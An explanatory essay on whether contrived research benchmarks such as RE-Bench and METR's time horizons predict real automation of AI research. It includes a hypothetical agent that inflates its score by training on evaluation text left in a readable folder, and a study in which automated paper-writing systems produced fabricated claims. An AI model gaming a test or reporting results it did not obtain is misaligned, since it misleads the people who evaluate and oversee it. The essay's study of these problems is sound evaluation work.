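# Do contrived research tasks predict the real automation of machine learning research?

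## The inference from a test score to an automated laboratory

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a person. A few companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, employ researchers and engineers to make each new model better than the last, and these laboratories already use their own models for part of that work. How much more of it the models could take over also matters outside the companies, because if AI systems did most of the research that improves AI systems, progress might accelerate until the people responsible for supervising it could not keep up. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of such an "intelligence explosion" in 1964. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Builds AI*, their account of a workshop with laboratory staff, officials and academics, that OpenAI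 aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that the existing data on how far such automation has come are mostly test results. An evaluator gives an AI system a small research task with a stated goal and a time limit, and a program scores its work. These tasks are contrived, meaning that somebody set their goals, rules and resources for measurement, and no project needed the result. People infer from high scores that laboratories will soon be able to automate much of their research.

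### What the researchers do all day

In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), eight researchers described their work as a loop in which they form a hypothesis, run an experiment, look at the result and start again. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory wants a language model that costs less to run on long documents.

Much of the computation a language model needs to process a long document goes to attention, which relates each word to all the words before it, so the computation grows roughly with the square of the document's length. A researcher proposes sparse attention, which relates each word to only a selected few. She has other ideas too, but not enough computer chips to try them all, so someone has to choose, and choosing this one means dropping another.

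Then she designs an experiment to compare two copies of an existing model, one with the new attention and one unchanged. She will train both a little further, by the same amount and on the same data, and test them on questions about long documents.

Writing the code comes next, and it can take far longer than coming up with the idea. One of Owen's interviewees had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. Others described bugs in graphics-chip code that appear on one run and vanish on the next.

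Running the experiment can be as simple as starting a program, but at large scale, engineers spread the training over many machines and monitor it. If the loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) jumps partway through, someone must decide whether to go back to the last saved copy or let the run continue.

Last, the researcher analyses the result. If the modified model does worse, sparse attention may throw away something the model needs, or the code may contain a mistake that never produced an error message. Which explanation is right determines what the researcher tries next. One interviewee worried that if an AI system were given the job and reported that the method failed, it would be unclear whether the method was bad or the system had botched it.

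These stages take very unequal amounts of time. Owen's interviewees considered hypotheses and planning vital but fairly quick, and coding and debugging slow, even for senior people. Toner and colleagues similarly distinguish the tasks of research scientists, such as deciding what to test and making sense of surprises, from those of research engineers, who build things and keep them running. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the work more finely, into seven steps from idea to written report. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has six categories and more than sixty tasks, and is modelled on the database in which the US government describes occupations. Epoch AI cautions that future AI systems might make progress by routes that look nothing like present human work, and a list of human tasks would not cover those routes.

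### The vocabulary of testing

A benchmark is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines it more exactly as a combination of test data and a performance metric that a community of researchers takes to represent some task or ability. Anyone can inspect the data and the metric, but it is an assumption that they represent that task or ability.

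An agent is a language model with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through many steps toward a goal with little or no human help. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the extra software that makes this possible "scaffolding". Benchmark scores can depend heavily on scaffolding, so a result describes the model and its scaffold together.

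A human baseline records how people perform on the tasks given to an AI system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, under the same conditions as the AI system, with the same instructions and access to tools. Most such adults could not fix a broken training script, so evaluators recruit specialists for research tasks. The baseline may be a score or a time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it took human testers. METR uses those times to compute a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

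In automatic scoring, a program grades the work by running a suite of checks on the agent's code or measuring the loss of the model the agent trained. RE-Bench, a set of small research-engineering problems, is scored this way. Some tasks can be graded either by people or by a program. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI designed for expert human graders, but whose commonly reported results come from a version graded by a language model.

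### Why not just watch real research?

Money is one reason. A METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), estimates the cost of human baselines for fifty new 32-hour tasks. With two people per task, they would take 3,200 hours of specialist time, which could easily cost more than $1 million, not counting task design. A real project might take one researcher three months, or about 500 working hours. Baselines for fifty such projects, again with two people each, would take 50,000 hours and cost more than $15 million at the same rate.

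Trials of agents in real settings cost less than that but are still hard to repeat in bulk, and nobody runs them hundreds of times to get an average. Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The trial cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on developing the app and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had finished its review. An experiment at Anthropic in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run, cost about $20,000.

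Evaluations also have to keep up with new models. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. It has built automated tests that can keep up, while experts continue to do slower "deep dives". A controlled study of how much AI helps people can take months, and by then the laboratories may have moved on to another model. It is hard even for benchmarks to keep pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) say in the title of their paper that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to ...".

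Contrived tasks also let us directly compare two models' scores on the same forty tasks under the same rules, unlike their results on two different real projects. Kapoor and colleagues, who advocate trials in real settings, concede that such trials cannot cleanly rank models, because one model's results may vary more from run to run than two models differ from each other.

Outsiders also have trouble studying the real research because it is secret, whereas anyone can run a public benchmark. METR obtained unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

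The last reason is that benchmarks may give early warning. Toner and colleagues call them leading indicators, because a model has an ability before a company reorganises its work around it. Records of how laboratories use AI show this only later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists self-improvement among the capabilities the company tracks, partly because it could make human control more difficult, and several laboratories tie safeguards to thresholds for such capabilities. A test that only confirmed automation after the fact would be little help in deciding when those safeguards are needed. However, Chan and colleagues think raw benchmark scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far off it is.

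### Four premises

Getting from a score to a forecast about a laboratory takes four premises:

1. The tasks resemble the work.
2. The score reflects ability and not shortcuts.
3. The ability carries over to real projects.
4. Ability on projects speeds up research as a whole.

Each can hold to a degree and can fail independently of the others. Suppose a laboratory tests an agent on forty tasks. In each task, the agent gets a small language model, the code that trains it and eight hours to lower the model's loss, which a program measures at the end. The agent beats human specialists on thirty-six of the tasks, and the laboratory's managers conclude that their research will go twice as fast with it.

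The managers could be wrong simply because their researchers seldom do the kind of work the test measures. This could happen even if the agent earned its score without cheating, tunes training scripts just as well in real projects, and saves hours that bring the next model forward. Tuning scripts might take only a few hours of a researcher's week, with the rest spent choosing data and puzzling over odd results, which the test didn't include. Epoch AI describes this gap by contrasting adjusting a small, old model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success.

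Researchers disagree about how wide the gap is. Owen showed his interviewees the same few sample test tasks, including the sparse-attention swap. One said that a model able to do it would automate 60% of their time, while another put it at "hours or days in a multi-month project". Six of the eight expected an AI system that passed such tests to automate a substantial share of researchers' hours, and two objected that their own work was more open-ended than the tests.

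Now suppose the tasks are a fair sample of what the staff do, but the score overstates the agent's skill. The text used to measure the loss was in a folder that the agent could read, and the agent lowered the loss by training the small models on that text. An agent with the skill that the score seemed to show would have done well on real projects and sped up the laboratory, but this agent lacks that skill. Less blatant shortcuts can also inflate scores. Kapoor and colleagues argue that a task precise enough to serve as a benchmark is also precise enough for developers to train toward, so scores can rise while the underlying ability stays the same. Test questions also leak into training data, a problem that Bengio and colleagues call data contamination.

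A score can also understate what an agent is able to do. Kapoor and colleagues describe agents that could do a task but fail because a website asks them to prove they are human, or because they reach a limit on requests. If a laboratory's agent failed thirty-six tasks for reasons like these, its managers would be wrong to take the failures as evidence that it lacked the ability to do them.

Even if the agent has the skill and the test tasks are typical, the skill may not transfer to a real project. In the test, the agent got clean code and a single number to lower. On a real project, the same request comes with a codebase that other people change every day, a decision from last spring that nobody wrote down, and a team that cannot agree on what would count as an improvement. The agent may stall, or lower the loss but break a colleague's experiment, and the laboratory would not speed up as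 its managers hoped. Toner and colleagues call such work "messy" and say that current tests contain drastically too little of it. The way developers train models is another reason to expect this problem. Newsroom America, summarising an article in *MIT Technology Review*, attributes much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for success. Such training is easier where a program can check the answer than where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

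Finally, suppose the managers are right that the tasks match the work, the score is genuine, and on real projects the agent does in one day what used to take the staff ten. Research may still not go twice as fast, because people's working time is only part of what a project takes. Suppose that for 60% of a project's duration everyone is waiting for training runs to finish, on chips that are already busy day and night. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, gives the overall speedup. If a fraction *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With *p* = 0.4 and *s* = 10, the speedup is about 1.56. An infinitely fast agent would only raise it to 1.67.

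Participants at the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether real laboratories look like this. Some expected such bottlenecks to limit progress, while others expected faster research to remove them. Another possibility was that people would keep finding new kinds of work that AI systems could not yet do. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the matter in advance, because each side can explain contrary observations as temporary.

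## What makes a research task contrived

Every research benchmark leaves out some of the work it is meant to represent, usually for a practical reason. METR, for example, built RE-Bench to compare AI agents with human experts, and it wanted realistic tasks but still had to make them artificial. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes seven "environments", each of which a human expert attempts for eight hours. An environment is a computer with starting code, written instructions and a program that computes a score.

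*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) lists the goal and scoring rule of each environment. Two environments are about speed. In Optimize LLM Foundry, the agent gets a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an already trained model a little further) and must make the script run faster without changing what it does. In Optimize a Kernel, the agent writes a low-level program for a graphics chip (GPU) that computes running totals over 100 billion inputs as fast as possible.

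Three more tasks are about lowering a model's loss. Fix Embedding gives the agent a language model with scrambled embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word, so the list for "dog" may now be assigned to another word. The agent has to recover as much of the model's old performance as it can. In Restricted Architecture MLM, the agent builds a model from a limited set of operations, and in Scaling Law Experiment, it predicts the best shape for a larger model.

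In the last two environments, the agent gets better answers from an old model. In Finetune GPT-2 for QA, the agent turns GPT-2, a small model from 2019, into a chatbot. A larger model then judges whether its answers are better than those of two rival versions. In Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest, the agent writes prompts and software to help GPT-3.5 solve competition programming problems in Rust. The score is the percentage of problems solved from a set of 175 that the agent has not seen.

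### A language model without division

A masked language model (MLM) learns to fill in blanks in text. An engineer can normally assemble one from ready-made parts in PyTorch, a machine learning library. In the Restricted Architecture MLM task, the agent may use only some of PyTorch's basic operations, which don't include division or exponentiation.

The first part of the model to break is attention, which uses a function called softmax to turn each word's relevance score into a weight, with the weights adding up to one. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so it needs both of the forbidden operations. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and then weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. One way round this is to set negative scores to zero and multiply the rest by a small constant. The weights no longer add up to one, but the model may still learn.

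The agent also has to give up layer normalisation, because it divides by a measure of the spread of the numbers inside the network. Layer normalisation keeps those numbers from growing or shrinking out of control as they pass from layer to layer. Without it, the agent might start training from smaller weights or scale down what each layer adds, and then has to train the model to see whether the loss falls or training diverges. If training diverges, the cause could be the improvised attention, the missing normalisation or a learning rate that is too high, and testing each explanation uses up some of the eight hours.

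At the end, a program measures the loss on a standard collection of web text and records log(loss − 1.5), so the score improves by the same amount each time the agent halves the distance between the loss and 1.5. Lowering the loss from 4.5 to 3 improves the score as much as lowering it from 3 to 2.25.

In *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Neev Parikh, who helped create RE-Bench, agreed that this setup is contrived and that a real engineer would probably never have to work without division. METR wanted a problem that standard techniques could not solve and that nobody had written up on the internet. An agent can only do well if it understands what softmax and layer normalisation are for and can achieve the same effect another way.

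That is a real research skill, and the researcher who tried sparse attention needed it too. But she had a practical reason for her change. Nobody needs a language model without division, so the agent never has to consider whether the change is worth making.

### Predicting the shape of a larger model

In Scaling Law Experiment, the final training run has a compute budget of 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The agent must choose the number of training steps and the model's hidden size, which is roughly how many numbers the model uses to represent each word. A larger hidden size requires more computation per step, so the model gets fewer steps for the same budget. If the hidden size is too small, the model cannot store much of the information in its training data, and if it is too large, the budget runs out before the model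 has learned much.

The rules require every experiment to use less than 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a fiftieth of the final budget. The agent therefore can't use the obvious method of training several widths at the full budget and keeping the best. It has to extrapolate from smaller experiments.

An engineer would pick a few small budgets, train models of several widths at each, and note which width gave the lowest loss. Suppose the best width is 64 at 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP, 128 at 10<sup>14</sup> and 256 at 10<sup>15</sup>, doubling with each tenfold increase in budget. The final budget is 500 times the largest of these budgets, or about 2.7 tenfold increases, which gives a width of 256 × 2<sup>2.7</sup>, or about 1,660. The number of training steps follows from the width and the budget. The engineer would also extend the curve of lowest losses to predict the final model's loss.

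The pattern may not hold that far out. The agent must also decide whether to spend its time on many runs that use little compute or on a few close to the limit. The score is the submitted design's loss plus the error in the predicted loss, so a bad forecast worsens the score even when the design is good.

This task is much closer to a laboratory's work than building a model without division. Parikh said that the leading companies do such studies all the time, because they cannot repeat a large training run until they get it right. Its scale is artificial, though. A company's final run may occupy thousands of chips for months, whereas a single H100, a common training GPU, could finish the task's final run in under an hour, and only the rules stop the agent from trying it.

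### Putting the scores on one scale

Seconds, losses and percentages cannot be averaged as they stand, so METR converts each result to a normalised score:

normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

The environment's starting solution scores 0, and its author's reference solution scores 1. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that in Optimize LLM Foundry, the script took 300 seconds at the start and 94 seconds in the reference solution, and the model cut it to 47 seconds. The environment records the logarithm of the time, so the normalised score is (ln 300 − ln 47) / (ln 300 − ln 94) = 1.85 / 1.16, or about 1.6.

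Google DeepMind describes the same result as double the human baseline, which is true of the speed. Measured in seconds, the score would be 253 / 206, or about 1.2. The same script could therefore count as 20%, 60% or 100% better than the reference, depending on the scale, and an average over seven environments depends on seven such choices of scale.

A score of 1 is also higher than an ordinary expert reaches in the time allowed. Parikh said that authors read up on the best techniques and then spent several days, perhaps a week, on their reference solutions. The first gains are meant to be easy and the later ones hard, so a score of 0.5 takes much less than half the skill or effort of a score of 1.

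### Experts and agents in 2024

Wijk and colleagues collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts; 82% of the attempts scored above zero and 24% matched or beat the reference solution. The experts included professional contacts of METR's staff, graduate students, and applicants for METR's engineering jobs. METR tried to give each expert a problem that suited their background, and let them use the internet and language models. Parikh thought the best people in the world would do substantially better, but many of them work at companies that METR could not recruit from.

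The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per environment. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

However, nobody worked for 32 hours. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that the human result at 32 hours is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts. METR drew attempts at random from different people, kept the highest score, and averaged over many such draws. Suppose four experts score 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.1. Their average at eight hours is 0.5. There are six ways to pick two of them, and the better score of each pair averages 0.8, so 0.8 is the human score at 16 hours. This method measures how much it helps to hire more people and keep the best result, not how much one person would achieve by carrying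 on for a second day.

METR treated the agents in the same way but could split their time into shorter runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in 30-minute runs, so it got sixteen fresh starts in eight hours. Parikh said that people got little done in the first two hours, because they were reading and getting oriented, and then improved quickly. Agents had code running within minutes but tended to get stuck on their first idea, and starting from scratch worked much better than continuing. The model's input and output for an eight-hour run cost about $123, around a fifteenth of what METR paid an expert.

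Making repeated attempts and keeping the best only makes sense under artificial conditions. Someone has to be able to tell which attempt was best, and in RE-Bench both people and agents can check their scores as they work. Failed attempts must also leave no damage behind. Parikh said the method would fail completely on tasks that allow only one try or where actions are hard to reverse. A laboratory cannot launch sixteen large training runs and keep the best, so the agents' eight-hour result partly reflects a strategy that is often unavailable in real projects.

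These numbers are for models from 2024. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives more recent pass rates, calculated from METR's records, where passing means roughly matching the average score of experts who worked for about eight hours. OpenAI's o1-preview, from the original study, passed in 1% of runs, and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed in 9%. Claude Opus 4.5 passed in 62%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which METR had tested by February 2026, passed in 97%. GPT-5.3-Codex, tested at about the same time as Opus 4.6, passed in only 25%. But for the best models, the finding that people overtake agents when given more time is out of date.

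Laboratories have used RE-Bench in safety decisions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) cites it in judging whether a model is close to a level of research ability that would call for stronger safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro had improved, especially on Scaling Law Experiment and Optimize LLM Foundry, but its overall score was substantially below the company's alert threshold. Three months later, Google DeepMind reported a normalised average of 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, up from 1.04 for its predecessor but also below the threshold. The company therefore uses the test mainly to rule out that level of ability when a score is low enough, and does not treat beating the reference solutions on average as a sign that a model could soon automate its research.

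### What the constraints are for

According to Parikh, METR wanted the benchmark to stay useful as models improve, so most of the goals are open-ended and even a very good solution leaves room for a better one. METR also wanted to see some progress early, because agents that all score zero can't be ranked. The environments therefore include a starting solution that already works and has some easy improvements available. A real project, however, often starts with no working code, and a researcher may have nothing to show for the first month even if the idea is good.

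Another reason was cost. No environment needs more than six GPUs and one needs none, the models are small and old, and an attempt takes eight hours. This removes most of what makes large-scale research hard, such as keeping a training run going on thousands of machines or persuading colleagues to give an experiment the chips it needs. Kwa and colleagues say that very few of METR's tasks penalize a single mistake, partly because paying people to attempt tasks would cost more if one mistake ruined the attempt. In a laboratory, a mistake in a long training run can waste weeks.

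METR also needed tasks that a program could score. According to Kwa and colleagues, this limits the form a solution can take and tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on good judgment. The task's designers have already decided that the loss on this text is what matters and how to measure it. Laboratory researchers spend part of their time making those decisions, and sometimes discover halfway through a project that they were improving the wrong metric. Agents also get constant feedback from the score, whereas a researcher may wait weeks to learn whether an idea was good.

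The strangest rules exist to block memorised answers. Tutorials on building a language model are common online, so a model could reproduce one without understanding it. METR banned division for this reason, and it chose Rust for the programming problems because solutions in more popular languages are easier to find. For HCAST, a larger collection of its tasks, METR keeps most of the content private so that developers don't train on it, by accident or on purpose. But remembering and reusing what others have done is a large part of competent research, and a test built to prevent copying gives no credit for knowing what to copy. A good engineer who needs a masked language model, for example, will copy a proven design and spend the time saved on other work.

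Finally, METR wanted a fair comparison with people, so agents and experts get the same instructions, machines and time. METR considered fixing the budget in dollars instead, but it would have had to vary spending on computation and labour separately, and hours were simpler. Since the experts have never seen the problem, everything they need must be in the instructions or easy to find. Kwa and colleagues use "context" to mean what experienced employees know and an outside expert does not, such as which bugs have turned up before or whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch to a proper repair. RE-Bench tasks require very little context. No colleague changes the code during the eight hours, and there is nobody to consult or persuade.

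This kind of fairness can favour either the agent or the human. A newcomer is slower than someone who knows the project, so an agent that beats newcomers may still lose to the project's staff. METR found that contractors took several times as long as a project's own maintainers. But the agent might also do better with access to the team's notes and old experiments, which no benchmark task includes.

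Contrivance can make a task easier or harder than real work. A clear goal, instant feedback and retries without penalty make it easier, whereas banning the standard tools makes it harder. An agent could fail Restricted Architecture MLM, which bans division, and still be very useful to engineers who can use division in their models. We therefore can't tell from the artificiality alone whether a score is too high or too low as a guide to real work.

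### Other ways to set a research task

MLE-bench makes different compromises. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to make the best predictions from a set of data. Zhang and colleagues explain that an agent trains a model and submits its predictions, and its score is compared with those of the original competitors. In the original experiments, o1-preview did well enough for a medal in 16.9% of attempts. With eight attempts per competition, it did so at least once in 34.1% of competitions. The comparison with people is only approximate because a new test set often had to be made from the original training data, so the agents and the original competitors did not face exactly the same test.

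Kaggle problems were set for competitions, not to test AI, but they still come with clean data and a single number to improve. Replicating a published paper is less tidy. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce 20 papers from a 2024 conference without seeing the authors' code. The original authors helped write detailed marking schemes, which a language model applies.

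Salunkhe and colleagues built a benchmark from 100 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. For each paper, they chose in advance one result, such as an accuracy of 79.42% on a set of satellite images, that the agent must reproduce within a stated tolerance. The agent has to install the software, fix whatever breaks and decide how to use a limited amount of GPU time. A separate language model then checks the logs for evidence that the agent actually produced the number it reports.

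Salunkhe and colleagues also gave agents only what each paper's original authors had released. The best agent in each group reproduced 41% of the papers with code, data and trained models, 27% of those with code but no trained model, and 15% of those without code. The groups contain different papers, so missing code may not explain the whole drop, but the drop suggests how much a benchmark can overstate agents' ability by including only papers with working code. Failed attempts used on average 29% of their allowance, so more computing power would probably not have rescued most of them. The four agents tested were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2. None of them is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the results do not show what the strongest models can do.

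In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) summarised eight prize-winning papers from 2025 and asked six automated paper-writing systems to write whole papers from the summaries. The systems produced 45 manuscripts. Eight were too short to review, and automated reviewers accepted 10 of the other 37. Human experts judged those 10 much more harshly, reporting fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews.

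| Benchmark | What the agent starts with | What it must produce | Who or what grades it |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Working code and a number to improve | A better solution within a time limit | A program |
| MLE-bench | A competition's description and data | Predictions on hidden test data | A program, using old leaderboards |
| PaperBench | A paper without its code | A replication from scratch | A language model with a marking scheme |
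| RECLAIM | A paper and whatever its authors released | One chosen result from the paper | A language model that checks the logs |
| MLReplicate | A summary of a paper | A complete manuscript | Automated reviewers, then people |

Tasks further down the table look more like research, but their grades are harder to trust. In Gaddipati and colleagues' study, the overall ratings of automated and human reviewers had a correlation of only 0.29, although that figure is very uncertain because it comes from 10 papers. Human reviewers slightly preferred CycleResearcher to the other systems, even though it does not run experiments. Reviewers who see only the manuscript may reward good writing about results that nobody obtained. The systems used older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini. Newer models may invent fewer results, but reviewers would still need the logs to check. RECLAIM avoids much of this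 problem by fixing the result in advance and checking how the agent got it, but this means the agent never has to decide which result is worth reproducing.

### How to compute a time horizon

These benchmarks use different units, so a medal rate cannot be compared with a normalised score. METR's time horizon puts tasks on a common scale by how long they take people. Kwa and colleagues combined the seven RE-Bench environments with 97 tasks from HCAST, which take people between a minute and 30 hours, and 66 tasks that take seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script.

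They first estimated how long each task takes a human. Where several people had succeeded, they took the geometric mean of their times, so times of one hour and four hours give an estimate of two hours. They rated every RE-Bench environment at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of experts who had worked for seven to nine hours. Then they ran each agent about eight times per task and recorded every run as a success or a failure.

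The last step is to fit a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the agent's 50% time horizon and *β* a number that says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time. We choose the *h* and *β* that best fit the agent's successes and failures. When *t* equals *h*, *t*/*h* is 1 and the probability is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the same curve passes through 80%.

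Kwa and colleagues found a 50% horizon of 39 minutes for OpenAI's o1, and they report that 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter. If o1's 80% horizon was five times shorter, it was about 8 minutes, and *β* must be about 0.86. On the curve, o1 would then fail about one in five tasks that take a person 8 minutes, and would complete 28% of two-hour tasks and 10% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the agent runs, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and an agent may reliably complete some and reliably fail others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on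 about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those.

The human times are less reliable than the formula suggests. Kwa and colleagues counted only successful attempts, so tasks that many people failed may have ratings that are too short. They also computed a time horizon for the human testers, using the same method as for the models, and got about an hour and a half, although METR was paying the testers for up to eight hours. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because the payment scheme gave testers a reason to give up early and move on to another task.

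The choice of tasks also affects a model's measured horizon. When METR enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance. The new collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable on this collection, and by November 2026 it was using harder tasks to measure the best models.

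A time horizon also reflects whatever is artificial about the tasks used to measure it. METR says that its two-hour tasks are best understood as what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and that they are much "cleaner" than most paid work. Even so, Kwa and colleagues concluded from this measure that a substantial part of AI research would probably be automated once the best models' horizons reached tens of hours.

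## What would count as real automation

Kwa and colleagues' forecast depends on what it means to automate "a substantial part" of AI research. Toner and colleagues use "AI R&D automation" for any use of AI that speeds up AI research, which would include using a chatbot to find a missing bracket in code. At the other extreme, Anthropic's safety policy describes a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Laboratories met the first definition years ago. Anthropic said in November 2026 that its newest model did not seem close to meeting the second (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). To find out whether a test score predicts automation, we first have to choose an outcome between these two and decide how to measure it.

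### The criterion problem

Industrial psychologists have the same difficulty when they check whether hiring tests predict job performance. They call the outcome a test should predict the *criterion*. The *ultimate criterion* would cover everything that matters about how well someone does the job. Nobody can measure that, so employers settle for an *actual criterion*, such as a supervisor's rating or a sales total. Gottfredson (1991), in *The Evaluation of Alternative Measures of Job Performance*, calls this one of the hardest problems in personnel research because there is generally no ultimate criterion to check the measures against.

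An actual criterion can be deficient or contaminated. The National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) defines criterion deficiency as leaving out or underrepresenting important parts of the outcome, and criterion contamination as including things that aren't part of it. A shop assistant's sales total is deficient if it leaves out the advice that brings customers back next month, and contaminated if it depends on how busy the street is. The textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* adds that deficiency matters little when the missing parts are unimportant, but that the missing parts may include things nobody thought of when choosing the measure.

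*Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from SIOP, the professional society for industrial psychologists, gives an example of contamination that is especially bad for judging tests. A supervisor learns that an employee got a top score on a reasoning test and rates the employee's decisions more highly because of it, so the test seems to predict performance even if it doesn't. A laboratory could make the same mistake if managers gave an agent more work because of its high benchmark score, and then took the amount of work it did as confirmation of the benchmark.

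### Code, tasks, hours, labour and progress

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest measure of automation to calculate. Chan and colleagues cite Google's figure that AI writes 50% of its new code. But this measure leaves out choosing what to test and working out why an experiment failed, and it counts ten lines that fix a failing training run the same as ten lines that draw a chart. It can also overstate AI's contribution, because an AI system may use more lines than a person would for the same job.

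A laboratory could instead record what share of delegated tasks its agents finish without help. This is closer to the real work, but the result depends on what staff choose to delegate. Suppose they give an agent 100 small tasks and it finishes 90. A year later the agent is much better, so they give it 100 harder tasks and it finishes 70. Its success rate has fallen even though it now does more of the laboratory's work. "Without help" is also hard to define if a researcher spent an hour writing the instructions.

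Time saved depends on which tasks we compare, although it seems a more direct measure. If an agent takes ten minutes to build a web page that would have taken a researcher two days, it has saved her two days only if she would otherwise have built the page. METR (2026) therefore asked AI users about speed and value separately in a survey, defining value as what the respondents, their teams or their managers would find valuable. Trials can instead underestimate the time saved, because developers may hold back some tasks that they do not want to do without AI, as 30% to 50% did in a study by METR (2026).

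Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's useful work per hour. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research after Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, defines this precisely with a thought experiment. A company could give up AI and in exchange have all its technical staff do everything X times faster, including meetings and thinking. Labour uplift is the X at which the company would be indifferent to the trade. Hiring X times as many people would be worth less, because they would have to coordinate. Nobody can observe X, so researchers have to estimate it from surveys or from models of how research works.

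The last candidate is research acceleration, the factor by which AI raises the rate at which new models improve. It is the closest of the five to an ultimate criterion, because progress could become too fast for people to supervise. It is easy to contaminate, since progress also speeds up when a company buys more chips or hires more people. It also needs a unit of progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked forecasters about a threefold acceleration and defined it through effective compute, which combines the amount of training computation with how efficiently developers use it. Some participants still seem to have understood the question differently.

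### From faster tasks to labour uplift

Amdahl's law relates time saved on tasks to labour uplift. Suppose AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A 100-hour job then takes 20 + 8 = 28 hours, a speedup of about 3.6 times.

Making the 80% twenty times faster rather than ten only raises the total speedup to about 4.2. Doubling the speed of the other 20% instead raises it to about 5.6. If the tasks in a benchmark all resemble the work that AI already does quickly, scores could keep rising for a long time with little effect on labour uplift.

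The same arithmetic explains why Redwood Research considers AI doing 90% of the work far less useful than a tenfold uplift. The speedup reaches ten only if the AI system's share takes no time and needs no supervision. In a 100-hour job, people would still have ten hours of their own work to do. If they also spend ten hours instructing and checking the agent, the job takes 20 hours and the speedup is five.

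Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work when part of it gets faster, but they often do more of the faster part. A researcher who can get code in minutes may test five ideas where she used to think for a week and test one. Assuming a fixed mix would understate what she gains from AI, although she gains less than if all her work had become as fast as the coding.

### Eight times the code

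Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) tried to estimate the labour uplift from this figure, though other METR staff dispute the note's assumptions. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and their mix of work stayed the same, even instant coding could only double their output, and therefore their code. An eightfold increase would mean that the mix has changed, that much of the new code is worth less than the old, or both.

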